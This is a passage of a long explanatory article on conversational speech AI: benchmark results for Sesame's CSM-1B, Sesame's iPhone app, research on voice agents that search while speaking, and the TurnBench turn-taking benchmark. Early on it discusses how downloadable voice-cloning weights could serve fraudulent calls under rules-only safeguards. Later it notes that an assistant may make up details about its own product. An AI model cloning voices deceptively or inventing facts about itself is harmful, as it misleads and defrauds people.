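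The copies appear to be good by the standards of 2025. *VibeVoice Technical Report*, a Microsoft paper by Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), reports software scores for how closely seven models matched the voices they received. CSM scored 0.685, just behind the larger of Microsoft's two models at 0.692, and the other five scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Voice matching was one of the things CSM did best, though a similarity score does not show whether a copy would deceive the speaker's family over the phone.

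The safeguards in Sesame's description of the model are rules for users, which prohibit imitating real people without explicit consent, making deceptive content such as fake news or fraudulent calls, and using the model for anything illegal or harmful. Sesame also says it is not responsible for misuse. The Decoder was unimpressed that the company offered only guidelines.

The criticism is fair, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and close accounts, but it loses that control once people have downloaded the files. A rule against fraudulent calls is unlikely to deter someone who plans to make one. Keeping the larger models private may have limited the quality of the speech a fraudster could produce, at least until other developers released models that were as good.

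The release did have a public benefit. Because anyone could run CSM-1B, researchers outside Sesame could test it.

### Independent tests

CSM did badly in the earliest of these tests, *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,645 difficult texts with sudden changes of emotion, foreign phrases, stutters, web addresses and formulas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each system's speech with that of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. CSM won 15.96% of the comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win, so 50% would have meant equal quality. Only Suno's Bark did worse.

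CSM's worst category for expression was emotional text, where it won 7.32% of comparisons. It often spoke in a monotone or added random interjections, and its pauses were poor. A speech recogniser got 32.32% of CSM's words wrong, about three times the rate for OpenAI's model.

These conditions did not suit CSM. Manku and colleagues gave it only the text, without any earlier conversation or a fixed voice, although Sesame says the model sounds best with context. The errors also came mainly from unusual material. The word error rate was 80.97% for web addresses, formulas and similar text, but only 2.74% for questions in plain English.

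The lack of context doesn't fully explain CSM's result, because the competing systems had no conversation to work from either. The choice of judge doesn't fully explain it, since four other AI judges gave CSM higher win rates, between 25 and 31%, but still ranked it last among the systems they compared. Eight people who rated a sample of the clips judged CSM less favorably than the original judge, Gemini, did.

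Peng and colleagues ran a test closer to CSM's purpose. They had six models perform eight conversation scripts, about an hour of speech in total, and asked 24 people to rate the results on a scale where higher is better.

| Model | Realism | Preference | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | 2.89 | 2.75 | 2.66% |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 2.95 | 2.83 | 5.94% |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | 3.34 | 3.38 | 2.39% |
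| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview TTS | 3.55 | 3.65 | 1.73% |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | 3.59 | 3.44 | 1.11% |
| VibeVoice-7B | 3.71 | 3.75 | 1.29% |

Listeners rated CSM lowest, though the gap between it and Higgs Audio is tiny compared with the variation among individual ratings. Its word error rate was respectable, which supports the view that it performs adequately on ordinary dialogue but poorly on web addresses. The scripts probably hurt its delivery because they averaged seven and a half minutes, far longer than its two-minute window, and a test with short exchanges would have suited it better.

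By July 2026, CSM-1B was an old model with many competitors. Ayllon and colleagues collected more than 785,000 human ratings of 31 speech generator configurations, including CSM-1B, but they do not mention it among the leaders in any category. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, from April 2026, ranked first for acting and expressiveness, and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5, from June, ranked first for sound quality. But Kokoro-82M, an older model from December 2024 with fewer parameters than CSM's decoder alone, was the best at keeping its voice stable over long passages.

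All the testers had an interest in the results. Manku and colleagues work at Boson AI, which makes Higgs Audio, Peng and colleagues tested Microsoft's own model, and Ayllon and colleagues work at the voice company Hume AI. Still, the two 2025 tests used different material and judges, and both placed CSM-1B near the bottom. Sesame's finding of no clear preference does not contradict the other findings, because it came from a model with a backbone eight times as large.

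### How speech generation has moved on

Later models have overcome some of CSM's limits. VibeVoice, from August 2025, can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. It uses only 7.5 frames a second, so 90 minutes take 40,500 frames, which fit within its limit of 65,536 tokens. It generates each frame by refining random noise into continuous values that describe the frame, instead of choosing numbered entries from codebooks.

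VibeVoice builds on Qwen2.5, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Iribe and Kumar list the lack of knowledge from such training as one of CSM's limitations. That knowledge could matter for delivery, since a model that processes the meaning of a sentence better is more likely to say it as a person would.

Other developers address the one-to-many problem in a second way, by letting users describe the delivery they want, such as relieved or sarcastic. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a win rate of 81.88% on Manku and colleagues' benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote all the texts before the test to show how well the model follows detailed instructions, so the score is not directly comparable with CSM's 15.96%. It does suggest that much expressive speech depends on telling the model what to express.

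CSM did not model turn-taking, so the demo needed other software to decide when a turn should begin. Iribe and Kumar expected that the full-duplex models they hoped to build would require changes from data collection to the last stages of training. They also planned to build larger models, support more than 20 languages and make more use of pre-trained language models.

Sesame does not appear to have said which speech model it uses in the iPhone app it released in May 2026. The app may use a larger CSM or a newer model, so CSM-1B's scores cannot replace a test of the app's voices.

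## The iOS preview of May 2026

Sesame released its iPhone app on 27 May 2026, fifteen months after it opened the web demo. Jiang wrote in the launch post that people in 39 countries could download the app from the App Store. Jiang also promised an Android version. The full app was free during this first phase, though new users might face a short waitlist. One early App Store reviewer reported getting in after less than an hour, and another wrote of waiting "quite a while".

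Jiang calls the idea behind the first version a "curiosity engine", meaning agents that help people learn, discover and reflect. The main technical novelty is that the agents, according to Jiang, search the web while talking and change what they are saying if the results require it.

### Four characters

Maya and Miles were already in the web demo, and Simone and Charlie were new. Sesame's *Getting started*, a user guide dated October 2026, describes each in one line: Maya is witty and imaginative, Miles is relaxed and blunt, Simone is energetic and good at going into depth, and Charlie is a casual sounding board for working things out.

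The guide compares Sesame's method to a writers' room in film or television. Writers, producers and actors work with the research team to decide who each character is, what it cares about and how it sees the world. Jiang adds that choosing the right agent for the moment is a large part of personalising the app.

The descriptions of the four agents differ more in manner than in purpose, since a collaborator, a thought partner and a sounding board do roughly the same job. Sesame does not appear to have published a comparison of how the agents respond to the same question.

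### Screen, text and memory

Jiang describes four features that go beyond talking:

- Search cards show results with images, so that users can picture what the agent is describing.
- Notes store the main points of a conversation for later. A reviewer who had used the web demo for over a year was pleased to be able, at last, to get work done with Maya out of the system.
- Texting lets people type to an agent when they would rather not speak aloud.
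- Deep Dives provide in-depth results on a subject.

All four are "voice-first", which means that the screen supports the spoken answer but users can ignore it and look up the details afterwards. Jiang expects the cards to give people more confidence in what the agents tell them. That is reasonable for people who read the cards, but Jiang also pictures people using the app on the way to work or on an evening walk, and with the phone in a pocket they can't use the cards to check what the agent says.

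Each agent has its own memory, which covers both voice and text, and agents do not share memories with each other. For example, someone might tell Maya on Monday about an upcoming job interview, then text Maya on Tuesday for help preparing. Maya already has the background, but Miles does not.

In Incognito Mode, an agent can use its existing memory but adds nothing to it. If the user turns it on for Wednesday's call and admits to not wanting the job, Maya can still draw on earlier conversations during the call. On Thursday, Maya will still have the interview in memory, but not that admission. According to Sesame's App Store listing, the company's servers do not keep these conversations either.

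The mode therefore keeps Maya from saving new information, but she can still bring up what she saved earlier. Someone who turned it on before handing the phone to a friend might expect Maya to remember nothing, but she could still mention the interview.

### The claim about searching while speaking

Waiting for a tool added about a second in the freight negotiations described earlier, and a question that needs several searches can take much longer. Jiang acknowledges that a slower response is usually more correct but feels unnatural if it takes too long.

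Sesame's solution is agents that "can run multiple parallel searches while speaking", work the results into the response as they arrive and, if necessary, change direction mid-sentence. Jiang compares this to how people keep thinking as they speak. Speaking while searching also gives the agents time for "agentic loops", in which a language model searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next.

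This is possible because speech takes much longer to play than to generate. *STITCH* (2025) describes a speech model that alternates chunks of silent reasoning with chunks of speech, working out what comes next while the audio plays. It scored 15% higher on maths problems than similar models that did not reason, and it started speaking just as soon.

Sesame has disclosed the idea, but its launch post has no figures for how soon the agents start speaking, how long their searches take, how often their answers are right, or how often they have to retract something. Jiang does not name the models or explain how search results reach the one that is speaking.

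A PCWorld reporter asked Maya about the technology and described it as a combination of Google's Gemma 4 language model and Sesame's own CSM-1B. If that description came from Maya, it is weak evidence, because Sesame warns users that its assistants sometimes make things up, including details about Sesame's products.

### One question, two searches

Suppose a user asks, "Can I visit the harbour museum on Monday?" The agent starts one search for the opening hours and another for recent notices. The times in this example are invented, and the agent speaks at three words a second.

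| Seconds after the question | What happens | What the agent can safely say |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both searches start | "The harbour museum on Monday, let me check." |
| 1.5 | The first search finds that the museum opens daily at ten | The agent is still finishing its first sentence |
| 3.0 | The first sentence ends | "It normally..." |
| 3.5 | The second search finds that the museum is closed this Monday for repairs | "...opens on Mondays, but this Monday it's closed." |

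Before any result arrives, the agent can safely repeat the question, say that it is checking, or offer something that does not depend on the searches. After the first result, it can give the usual hours, qualified with "normally" because the second search might turn up an exception.

In this example, talking while searching shortens the silence but delays the answer. The user hears a voice after 0.3 seconds but doesn't hear the word "closed" until about 6.3 seconds. An agent that stayed silent until both searches had finished could have said "No, it's closed" by 4.5 seconds.

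Suppose the agent had begun its second sentence with "Yes, it opens at ten", which the second result contradicts. The software can discard any speech that has not yet played, but the user has already heard the "yes", so the agent has to retract it: "Sorry, I've just seen that it's closed this Monday." The system also has to keep the mistake in its record of the conversation, or its later replies may not fit what the user heard.

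A correction in the same sentence takes a second or two. If the notice took 15 seconds to arrive, the user might have changed the subject or ended the call, still believing that the museum was open. Jiang describes only the mid-sentence case and does not explain what the agents do when a result comes too late.

### What researchers have measured

The closest published counterpart to this timeline is a version of Moshi, the full-duplex model from the first section, that can look things up. *MoshiRAG* (Chien, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) trains Moshi to emit a special token whenever a question needs outside knowledge. The token triggers a request that sends a transcript to a search engine or a larger language model. Meanwhile, Moshi keeps talking, starting with a filler or a rough answer and leaving the details for later in the reply. On average, the word that answered the question came 3.1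 seconds after the question ended. The designers aimed to complete each retrieval within two seconds.

With web search, the model answered 77.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 22.8% for the original Moshi. The search results themselves were right 84.9% of the time, so the model failed to give some correct answers that the search had found. Chien and colleagues assumed a delay of exactly 1.5 seconds for every web search because real response times were unstable. Their result therefore shows that a model can talk and use a search result that arrives on time, but not how well it handles the irregular delays of real searches.

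In *KAME*, Kuroki, Kubo and colleagues (2025) took a bigger risk by letting the speech model answer before it had the facts. While the user is still speaking, a large language model keeps drafting replies from the words so far, and the speech model follows the latest draft. In at least half of the sessions, the speech model began speaking before the question was over. Kuroki and colleagues noticed that it could correct itself when a new draft contradicted what it had already said, which is very close to what Jiang describes.

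Starting to speak early lowers the quality of KAME's answers. On a ten-point scale, KAME scored 6.43, compared with 2.05 for Moshi alone and 7.70 for a cascade that used the same language model but took 2.1 seconds to respond. The last drafts from KAME's language model scored 7.79 on their own, but the speech model had started speaking without them. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because a language model graded the transcripts, and a self-correction looks more repetitive in writing than it would sound in conversation.

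Another way to save time is to start searching before the user finishes speaking. *Stream RAG* (2025) reports that this cut the delay from using tools by 20%. Accuracy on a set of spoken factual questions rose from 11.1% to 34.2%.

When several requests run at once, the results may also come back out of order. *SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who asked a second question while the system was still working on the first request. The model had to answer the second question first, unless the user had asked for the original answer first and it was ready in time. After extra training, the model got the order right in 87.8% of cases.

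Yu and colleagues also trained their model, SALMONN-duo, to look things up only when it probably did not know the answer. It did so on 16% of easy questions and 61% of multi-step questions, while MoshiRAG did so almost every time. An agent that looks things up only when necessary has less need for filler. The two models were about equally accurate on the harder questions, and SALMONN-duo did better on the easy ones.

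Listeners seem to accept a later answer if they hear something useful while they wait. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) added a small second model that comments on the main model's progress through a maths problem. Silence during the reasoning fell from 12.82 seconds to 0.36, and accuracy barely changed (87.6% compared with 88.5%). The commentary continued for an average of 4.34 seconds after the answer was ready, but when three people judged each of 50 problems, they preferred the talking version to a silent one 85.3% of the time. Silences on these problems can last many seconds, so the result may not apply to a two-second pause before an assistant gives a museum's opening hours.

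### Full-Duplex-Bench-v3

The studies above mostly used questions in clean, computer-generated speech. Lin and colleagues tested commercial voice agents on recordings of real people who hesitated, paused and changed their minds. Their benchmark has 100 recordings from 12 speakers, with tasks in travel, finance, housing and online shopping. To pass a task, an agent has to call exactly the right tools with exactly the right details.

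The table also includes two research models that retrieve information while speaking. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark on MoshiRAG and on its own model, which inserts retrieved text directly into the speech model's context.

| System | Pass rate | Pass rate when the user corrects a detail | Spoke before the user had finished | Opened with filler | Time to the answer |
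|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 58.8% | 13.5% | 16.9% | 6.89 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35.3% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 4.25 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 8.9% | 7.26 s |
| Context Spanning | 47% | Not reported | 73.7% | 96.0% | 5.83 s |
| Cascade | 45% | 17.6% | 33.0% | 26.9% | 10.12 s |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 44.3% | 6.65 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 88.0% | 8.40 s |
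| MoshiRAG | 28% | Not reported | 58.5% | 92.3% | 7.69 s |

The best agent failed four in ten tasks overall and more than half of the hardest ones. The two models that retrieve while speaking were no more accurate than the others, and they talked over the user far more often than most. These results don't rule out the approach, because both are research models with about seven billion parameters, and Chien and colleagues trained MoshiRAG to answer questions, not to book flights.

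Filler speech hides a wait only if the search is already running. Ultravox started speaking after 3.88 seconds, sooner than any other system in the original test, but it usually said "Let me check on that" before it called a tool. The first tool call came at 6.01 seconds and the answer at 8.40.

Starting the search early carries a different risk. In one recording, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changes the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished, and searched for Rome. The cascade also searched for Rome, because its speech recogniser had finalised the first version of the request. Only GPT-Realtime handled the whole task correctly. When a different speaker made three clear finance requests without corrections, Gemini's speed was an advantage, and it finished in 3.92 seconds, compared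 with 9.20 for GPT-Realtime.

An agent like Sesame's must both drop a search when the user changes the request and drop a sentence when the search results contradict it. Every system did poorly on corrected requests, but those scores come from only about 20 recordings, so small differences between systems mean little.

Later results suggest that waiting for the user to finish speaking still helps accuracy. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, built a voice agent that speaks a short hold phrase and then stays silent while a text model uses the tools. It passed 48% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they ran in this turn-based way, passed 65%. The two systems also use different language models, so timing accounts for only part of the gap.

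Lin and colleagues did not test Sesame's agents, and their benchmark leaves out the situation Jiang's claim is about. Its tools are local stand-ins that return results instantly, which makes the comparison fair, but no agent has to fill a long wait or handle two searches that finish at different times. A test of this claim would need realistic delays and would need to count how often the agents say something that a later result contradicts, and how often they then correct it.

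### Early reviews and ratings

The first reactions were positive. PCWorld's reporter called the background searches novel and tested Maya with requests such as lunch recommendations. TestingCatalog's *sesame debutes ios app in preview with personal voice agents* (2026) reports that beta testers praised the responsiveness and natural feel of the conversations, but it does not name the testers.

Early reviewers on the App Store mostly praised the voices. One called them the best available and likened the app to Pi, an earlier conversational assistant from Inflection AI. Another suspected that the app existed to collect data, but recommended it as a way to show people how human an AI can sound. The reviewer who had waited "quite a while" wrote that everything had "come back accurately" so far, but didn't say how they had checked. The other reviewers didn't comment on whether the answers were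 right.

By mid-June the app had an average of 4.92 stars from about 1,100 ratings, according to AppGoblin, a site that tracks app statistics. At that average, at least 92% of the ratings must have been five stars.

These ratings are weak evidence of how well the app works. The people who left them sought out a new voice app in its first weeks, and some had waited for access or already spent a year with the web demo. Anyone who disliked the demo had little reason to download the app. The app was also free, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth paying for. A star rating covers the whole experience, so a user who enjoys talking to Maya may give five stars without noticing that one of its answers was wrong.

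AppGoblin also estimates that the app had 56,400 installs and 56,400 monthly active users. Neither number comes from Sesame, and they are probably not separate measurements, because if both were right, everyone who had installed the app would also have been using it, including people still on the waitlist. The site gives the same figure for installs over the past week and the past month, although the app had been out for almost three weeks. At best, the estimate suggests an early audience in the tens of thousands, far fewer than the million or more people who reportedly tried the web demo.

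## TurnBench, August 2026: testing when machines speak and stay silent

In August 2026, three months after the app came out, Sesame published TurnBench, a public test of conversational timing. It measures how well software detects that a speaker has finished and distinguishes an interruption from a backchannel such as "mm-hmm". Eskimez and colleagues explain that Sesame used the same method to develop its own models. They had found no existing test that could show how often a system speaks during a pause or stops for a backchannel.

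Sesame makes voice agents, so it had an interest in which skills the test would reward. But its partners included Shinji Watanabe of Carnegie Mellon University and Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University, who had worked on the main earlier tests. The scoring code and recordings are public, though the data licence forbids commercial use and voice cloning.

### What earlier tests lacked

For decades, researchers have tested turn-taking mostly on Switchboard, a collection of early-1990s phone calls between strangers. Eskimez and colleagues argue that these calls have a distinctive rhythm, so software that does well on them may do badly on other conversations.

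Eskimez and colleagues' own measurements support this only in part. The typical gap between speakers who did not overlap was almost the same in Switchboard and TurnBench (0.36 and 0.38 seconds), and the typical pause within one person's speech was the same (0.51 seconds). The big difference was in overlap, with 2.04 interruptions a minute in TurnBench and 0.86 in Switchboard. Switchboard therefore seems a fair test of pauses but a weak one of interruptions.

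In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Switchboard to train an automatic judge. Every 40 ms, it predicts whether a turn change, a backchannel, an interruption or none of these will come next. They also recorded 11 people, mostly themselves and their colleagues, talking with Moshi and with a small cascade system, for a total of about four hours per system. Moshi gave way to only 17.4% of the users' interruptions, and both systems almost never produced a backchannel.

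The judge matched what people had done more than 60% of the time on most measures, but less than 80% on many. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) criticises the judge's dependence on a single collection of human conversations, although its scores barely fell on two others. A more serious problem is that Arora and colleagues identified backchannels from a list of common short phrases, such as "okay" and "I see", and a list cannot distinguish an "okay" that means "go on" from one that means "let me speak".

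In *Full-Duplex-Bench*, Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) played 727 short clips to each system instead of using live participants. Nearly half of the clips were computer-generated, including all the interruptions. Any sound the system made counted as a backchannel if it lasted less than a second and contained fewer than two words, and otherwise as an attempt to take the floor. By this rule, a quick "sure" is a backchannel, but "I see" is an attempt to take the floor because it has two words.

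The second version, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026), replaced the clips with whole conversations. An OpenAI speech model played the user, for example a diner booking a table, and Google's Gemini rated the system's timing from one to five. On a sample of 120 sessions, Gemini's timing ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings. All three systems tended to get worse at timing as the conversation went on, which short clips could not have revealed. But a developer cannot tell from a rating of three out of five whether the system spoke too early or too late, or how often.

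Each test also defined its events differently, so a higher score on one of them might reflect only the definition.

### Thirty hours of conversation

TurnBench consists of 154 conversations between two people, about 30 hours in total. The team recorded 106 voice actors in 53 pairs, choosing people who already knew each other where possible. Each actor sat in a separate soundproofed booth, so each voice has its own track. The conversations are of six types:

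- Casual conversations are social talk that drifts from topic to topic.
- Task-oriented conversations have a goal that the pair must reach.
- In instructional conversations, an expert guides a learner.
- In collaborative ones, the pair reason about something with no fixed answer.
- Argumentative conversations are structured disagreements.
- In narrative ones, one person tells the other a story.

The actors knew the type of conversation and its opening topic, but nobody told them to interrupt or to say "mm-hmm". All the speech is in English and was recorded in a booth, without the traffic, echo and other voices that a phone picks up. Eskimez and colleagues warn that scores on such clean audio may not carry over to ordinary surroundings.

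Three annotators independently gave each stretch of sound one of 17 labels, which the scoring program merges into a few broad categories. A label entered the answer key if at least two annotators chose the same category and agreed on its start and end to within 200 ms.

To measure how well the annotators agreed, Eskimez and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. It is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce:

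kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

TurnBench's kappa is 0.78, which Eskimez and colleagues consider strong. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose two annotators typically agree on 85% of moments and would agree on 32% if they assigned the same labels at random. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.78.

TurnBench's answer key excludes about 14% of the labelled events. The annotators usually agreed on when these sounds occurred but not on how to classify them, typically when someone spoke over the other person and it was unclear whether they wanted the floor. The excluded events include many of the cases that people find hardest, so systems would probably score lower if TurnBench included them.

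### How the scoring works

TurnBench has two tracks. In the end-of-turn track, a system should report the 8,197 moments when a speaker gave up the floor and ignore 4,254 mid-turn pauses. In the interruption track, it should report 1,151 interruptions and ignore 17,511 backchannels and noises. The scorer leaves out failed attempts to take the floor because they sound just like successful ones at the start.

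A system submits a list of times for each speaker. A reported time is correct if it falls between 0.25 seconds before the labelled moment and 3 seconds after it. Systems must also give the time at which they decided. In the example in Sesame's *Score your predictions*, an event occurs at 0.7 seconds and a system detects it using audio up to 1.0 seconds, so it counts as a report at 1.0 seconds.

The following invented extract shows how this works. Ana is telling Ben about a new flat.

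| Time | What happens | What the detector reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.8 s | Ana pauses after "We found a flat" | End of turn at 2.6 s | False positive |
| 3.5–3.9 s | Ben says "mm-hmm" while Ana continues | Interruption at 3.7 s | False positive |
| 5.0–5.5 s | Ana pauses after "near the station" | Nothing | Correctly ignored |
| 5.8–6.1 s | Ben says "right" while Ana continues | Nothing | Correctly ignored |
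| 7.0 s | Ana finishes with "and we move in May" | End of turn at 7.4 s | Correct, 400 ms late |
| 8.5 s | Ben finishes asking "Is it noisy?" | Nothing by 11.5 s | Missed |
| 12.0 s | Ben cuts into Ana's answer with "Which line is it on?" | Interruption at 13.0 s | Correct, 1,000 ms late |

The detector identified one of the two ends of turn, so its recall is 50%. It wrongly marked one of the two pauses as an end of turn, so its false-positive rate is also 50%. For interruptions, its recall is 100% and its false-positive rate is 50%.

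The scorer does not count some late errors. If the detector had reacted to Ben's "mm-hmm" at 4.3 seconds, the scorer would have ignored the mistake because the sound had ended by 3.9 seconds, but an agent relying on that detector would still have stopped talking. Similarly, half the pauses in the corpus last about half a second or less, so when a slow detector wrongly reports the end of a turn, the speaker may already have resumed, and the error is not counted. The false-positive rates of slow systems may therefore understate the errors a user would notice.

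By contrast, the limit on early reports would have denied the detector credit for announcing the end of Ana's turn at 6.7 seconds, 300 ms before it happened, although people often start replying that early.

### Fourteen systems

Eskimez and colleagues used 38 of the conversations to tune any system with an adjustable threshold, choosing the setting that found the most events while wrongly reporting at most 10% of the non-events. They then tested 14 systems on the other 116 conversations. TurnBench ranks systems by recall, but only if their false-positive rate in the test is 15% or less. The last two systems in the table exceed that limit for ends of turn.

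| System | Ends of turn found | Pauses misjudged | Median delay | Interruptions found | Backchannels and noises misjudged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms | 94.5% | 10.7% | 994 ms |
| ESPnet | 82.6% | 7.8% | 862 ms | 57.3% | 8.0% | 210 ms |
| WavLM-Large (anchor) | 80.0% | 5.4% | 1,076 ms | 86.8% | 5.4% | 1,412 ms |
| Mimi endpointer | 78.2% | 7.8% | 645 ms | 89.9% | 10.6% | 1,007 ms |
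| Kyutai semantic VAD | 77.3% | 5.9% | 1,007 ms | 89.8% | 8.1% | 559 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms | 10.7% | 9.3% | 159 ms |
| ESPnet (per channel) | 71.1% | 8.1% | 730 ms | 61.1% | 13.5% | 859 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| WavLM-Large (causal) | 40.8% | 5.4% | 683 ms | 63.7% | 9.4% | 832 ms |
| WavLM-Base (causal) | 40.3% | 6.1% | 701 ms | 82.0% | 11.1% | 580 ms |
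| OpenAI semantic VAD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms | 48.4% | 27.1% | 196 ms |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| OpenAI server VAD | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms | 99.0% | 45.8% | 184 ms |
| Loudness detector | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms | 99.6% | 44.5% | 123 ms |

The loudness detector is the simplest. It reports an end of turn when a speaker's track goes quiet and an interruption when the listener's track becomes loud enough. It reacts to almost every dip in volume, and some dips fall in the quarter-second before a real ending, so its negative delay probably doesn't mean it can predict when a turn will end.

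Voice Activity Projection (VAP) leads on both tracks. *TASTE2* (2026) describes it as learning directly from audio to predict which of the two speakers will be talking in the near future. Its training recordings don't need to be labeled by hand, because each recording shows who spoke next. In TurnBench, VAP signals an end of turn when the probability that the speaker will keep the floor drops below a threshold, and an interruption when the probability that the listener will take the floor rises above a threshold.

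Most of the other trained systems sort each moment into categories such as "turn change" or "interruption". The ESPnet detector is the judge from *Talking Turns*. One version receives both voices mixed together, and another processes them separately. The Mimi endpointer reads the same kind of audio tokens that CSM produces. Kyutai's detector combines a speech recogniser with an estimate of whether the speaker has finished, and Smart Turn makes a similar estimate from short chunks of sound.

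Neither Kyutai's detector nor Smart Turn has a function for interruptions, so Eskimez and colleagues improvised one by inverting the probability that the interrupting speaker's turn was ending. Smart Turn was not designed for this task, so little can be concluded from its 10.7% result. VAP may also have had an advantage, because the team fine-tuned predictors that had usable training code on 104 hours of conversation labelled by TurnBench's own rules, but tested commercial tools unmodified.

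An interruption sounds like a backchannel at first, so the systems that react within about 200 ms either mistake far too many backchannels and noises for interruptions or miss a large share of the interruptions. VAP avoids most of these mistakes by taking about a second to react.

### OpenAI's two modes

OpenAI offers developers two ways to detect the end of a turn. Server VAD uses only the length of the silence. Semantic VAD adds a model that waits longer when the words suggest an unfinished thought.

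Server VAD detected 95.5% of turn endings but also mistook more than half of the pauses for endings. Johnson and Du Bois of Tavus, a conversational AI company, analysed more than a million silences and found that the chance of a real handover levelled off at around 40%, however long the silence lasted.

Semantic VAD has the opposite fault. It misjudged 1.8% of pauses but recognised only 30.3% of endings within three seconds. An agent using it would rarely cut users off, but would often leave them wondering whether it had heard them. It detected fewer than half of the interruptions, yet still misjudged 27.1% of the backchannels and noises.

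### Gemini and Moshi

Gemini 3.1 Live and Moshi converse in speech and do not explicitly signal the end of a turn. To test them, the team played one actor's side of a conversation to the model, which stood in for the other actor, and treated the start of each reply as a signal that the turn had ended. They then repeated the test with the other actor's side. They could not score interruptions this way because the model might not be speaking at the point where the recorded actor had interrupted.

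Gemini rarely spoke during pauses but left about a third of turn endings unanswered. It took its turn 65.7% of the time in TurnBench, close to the 65.5% that the first *Full-Duplex-Bench* reported for an older Gemini Live. The older model also took over in 31% of natural pauses, compared with 2.2% for the newer one. That drop may be progress, although the two tests chose their pauses differently.

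Moshi took over during 98% of pauses and answered 94% of finished turns in the short clips that Lin and colleagues played to it, but in TurnBench it misjudged only 4.4% of pauses and answered 23.3% of turns. Eskimez and colleagues report that Moshi gradually fell silent over long sessions. A silent model cannot interrupt, so the low false-positive rate is not evidence that Moshi can distinguish pauses from finished turns.

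The test set-up may have contributed to the silence. The actors were recorded responding to their original partner and cannot hear the model. If the model asks a question, the reply it hears will probably answer a different one, and if it stops replying, nobody prompts it to continue.

### What the rates mean in practice

Percentages don't show how often each kind of event occurs, so the following counts apply VAP's rates to the whole corpus. They are illustrative, because the rates come only from the test conversations.

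| | Ends of turn | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 8,197 | 1,151 |
| Detected | About 6,930 | About 1,090 |
| Missed | About 1,270 | About 60 |
| Pauses, or backchannels and noises | 4,254 | 17,511 |
| False alarms | About 230 | About 1,870 |
| Share of scored reports that are wrong | 3% | 63% |

Most of VAP's interruption reports would be wrong, even though its false-positive rate for interruptions is only about twice its rate for ends of turn. There are 15 backchannels or noises for every real interruption, so even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. VAP's 1,870 false alarms over 30 hours average about one a minute. An agent listening to only one of the two speakers would get about half as many, and each could make it stop mid-sentence unnecessarily.

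It is unclear how many of these false alarms would be reactions to an "mm-hmm". The corpus has 7,917 agreed backchannels, so more than half of the 17,511 non-events must be noises. If all of VAP's false alarms were on backchannels, it would be misjudging 24% of the backchannels, much more than the 10.7% in the table.

Kyutai's detector might be the better choice for a conversational agent. By the same calculation, it would find about 50 fewer interruptions than VAP but raise about 450 fewer false alarms, and it would typically decide 435 ms sooner. VAP ranks first because TurnBench ranks systems under the limit by recall.

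The type of conversation matters more for interruptions than for ends of turn, as VAP's results show.

| Type | Backchannels per minute | Ends of turn found | Backchannels and noises misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 5.20 | 82% | 13% |
| Task-oriented | 5.00 | 86% | 12% |
| Narrative | 4.76 | 82% | 9% |
| Instructional | 4.30 | 85% | 9% |
| Collaborative | 3.97 | 84% | 12% |
| Argumentative | 3.09 | 88% | 9% |

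Eskimez and colleagues conclude that false interruptions are concentrated in talk with many backchannels. Every system in the interruption track did misjudge a larger share in casual conversation than in arguments. But the number of backchannels can't be the whole explanation, because VAP misjudged a smaller share in storytelling than in collaborative conversation, even though storytelling has more backchannels. The kind of backchannel may matter too, since a listener's "mm-hmm" during a story is probably easier to recognise than an excited "yeah, yeah" from someone about to add an idea.

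### How people compare

When one actor took over from the other without interrupting, the new speaker began a median of 151 ms before the previous turn ended. With interruptions included, the median was 281 ms. This seems to conflict with the usual finding that people leave a gap of about 200 ms. The choice of conversations probably explains the difference. In TurnBench, 64% of speaker changes began in overlap, compared with 43% in Switchboard, and the actors often knew each other.

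People clearly anticipate endings in these recordings, but the 151 ms figure also varies with the sample, so it is not a constant of human conversation. Johnson and Du Bois measured every change of speaker in the 38 public conversations and found that the next speaker started a median of 48 ms before the previous one finished.

VAP's 368 ms isn't directly comparable to the human figure either, because the human figure measures when the reply begins, while VAP's measures only when the system decides that a reply is due. In the Salesforce cascade from the first section, the language model and speech synthesis take another 821 ms after the transcript is ready. If VAP replaced the cascade's 700 ms silence timer, speech recognition, at 402 ms, would be the slower of the two, and the first sound would come after about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5.

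Gemini's 1,234 ms includes producing the reply and sending it over the network. A cascade with VAP would therefore take about as long as Gemini to reach the first sound of its reply, although VAP looks more than three times as fast in the table.

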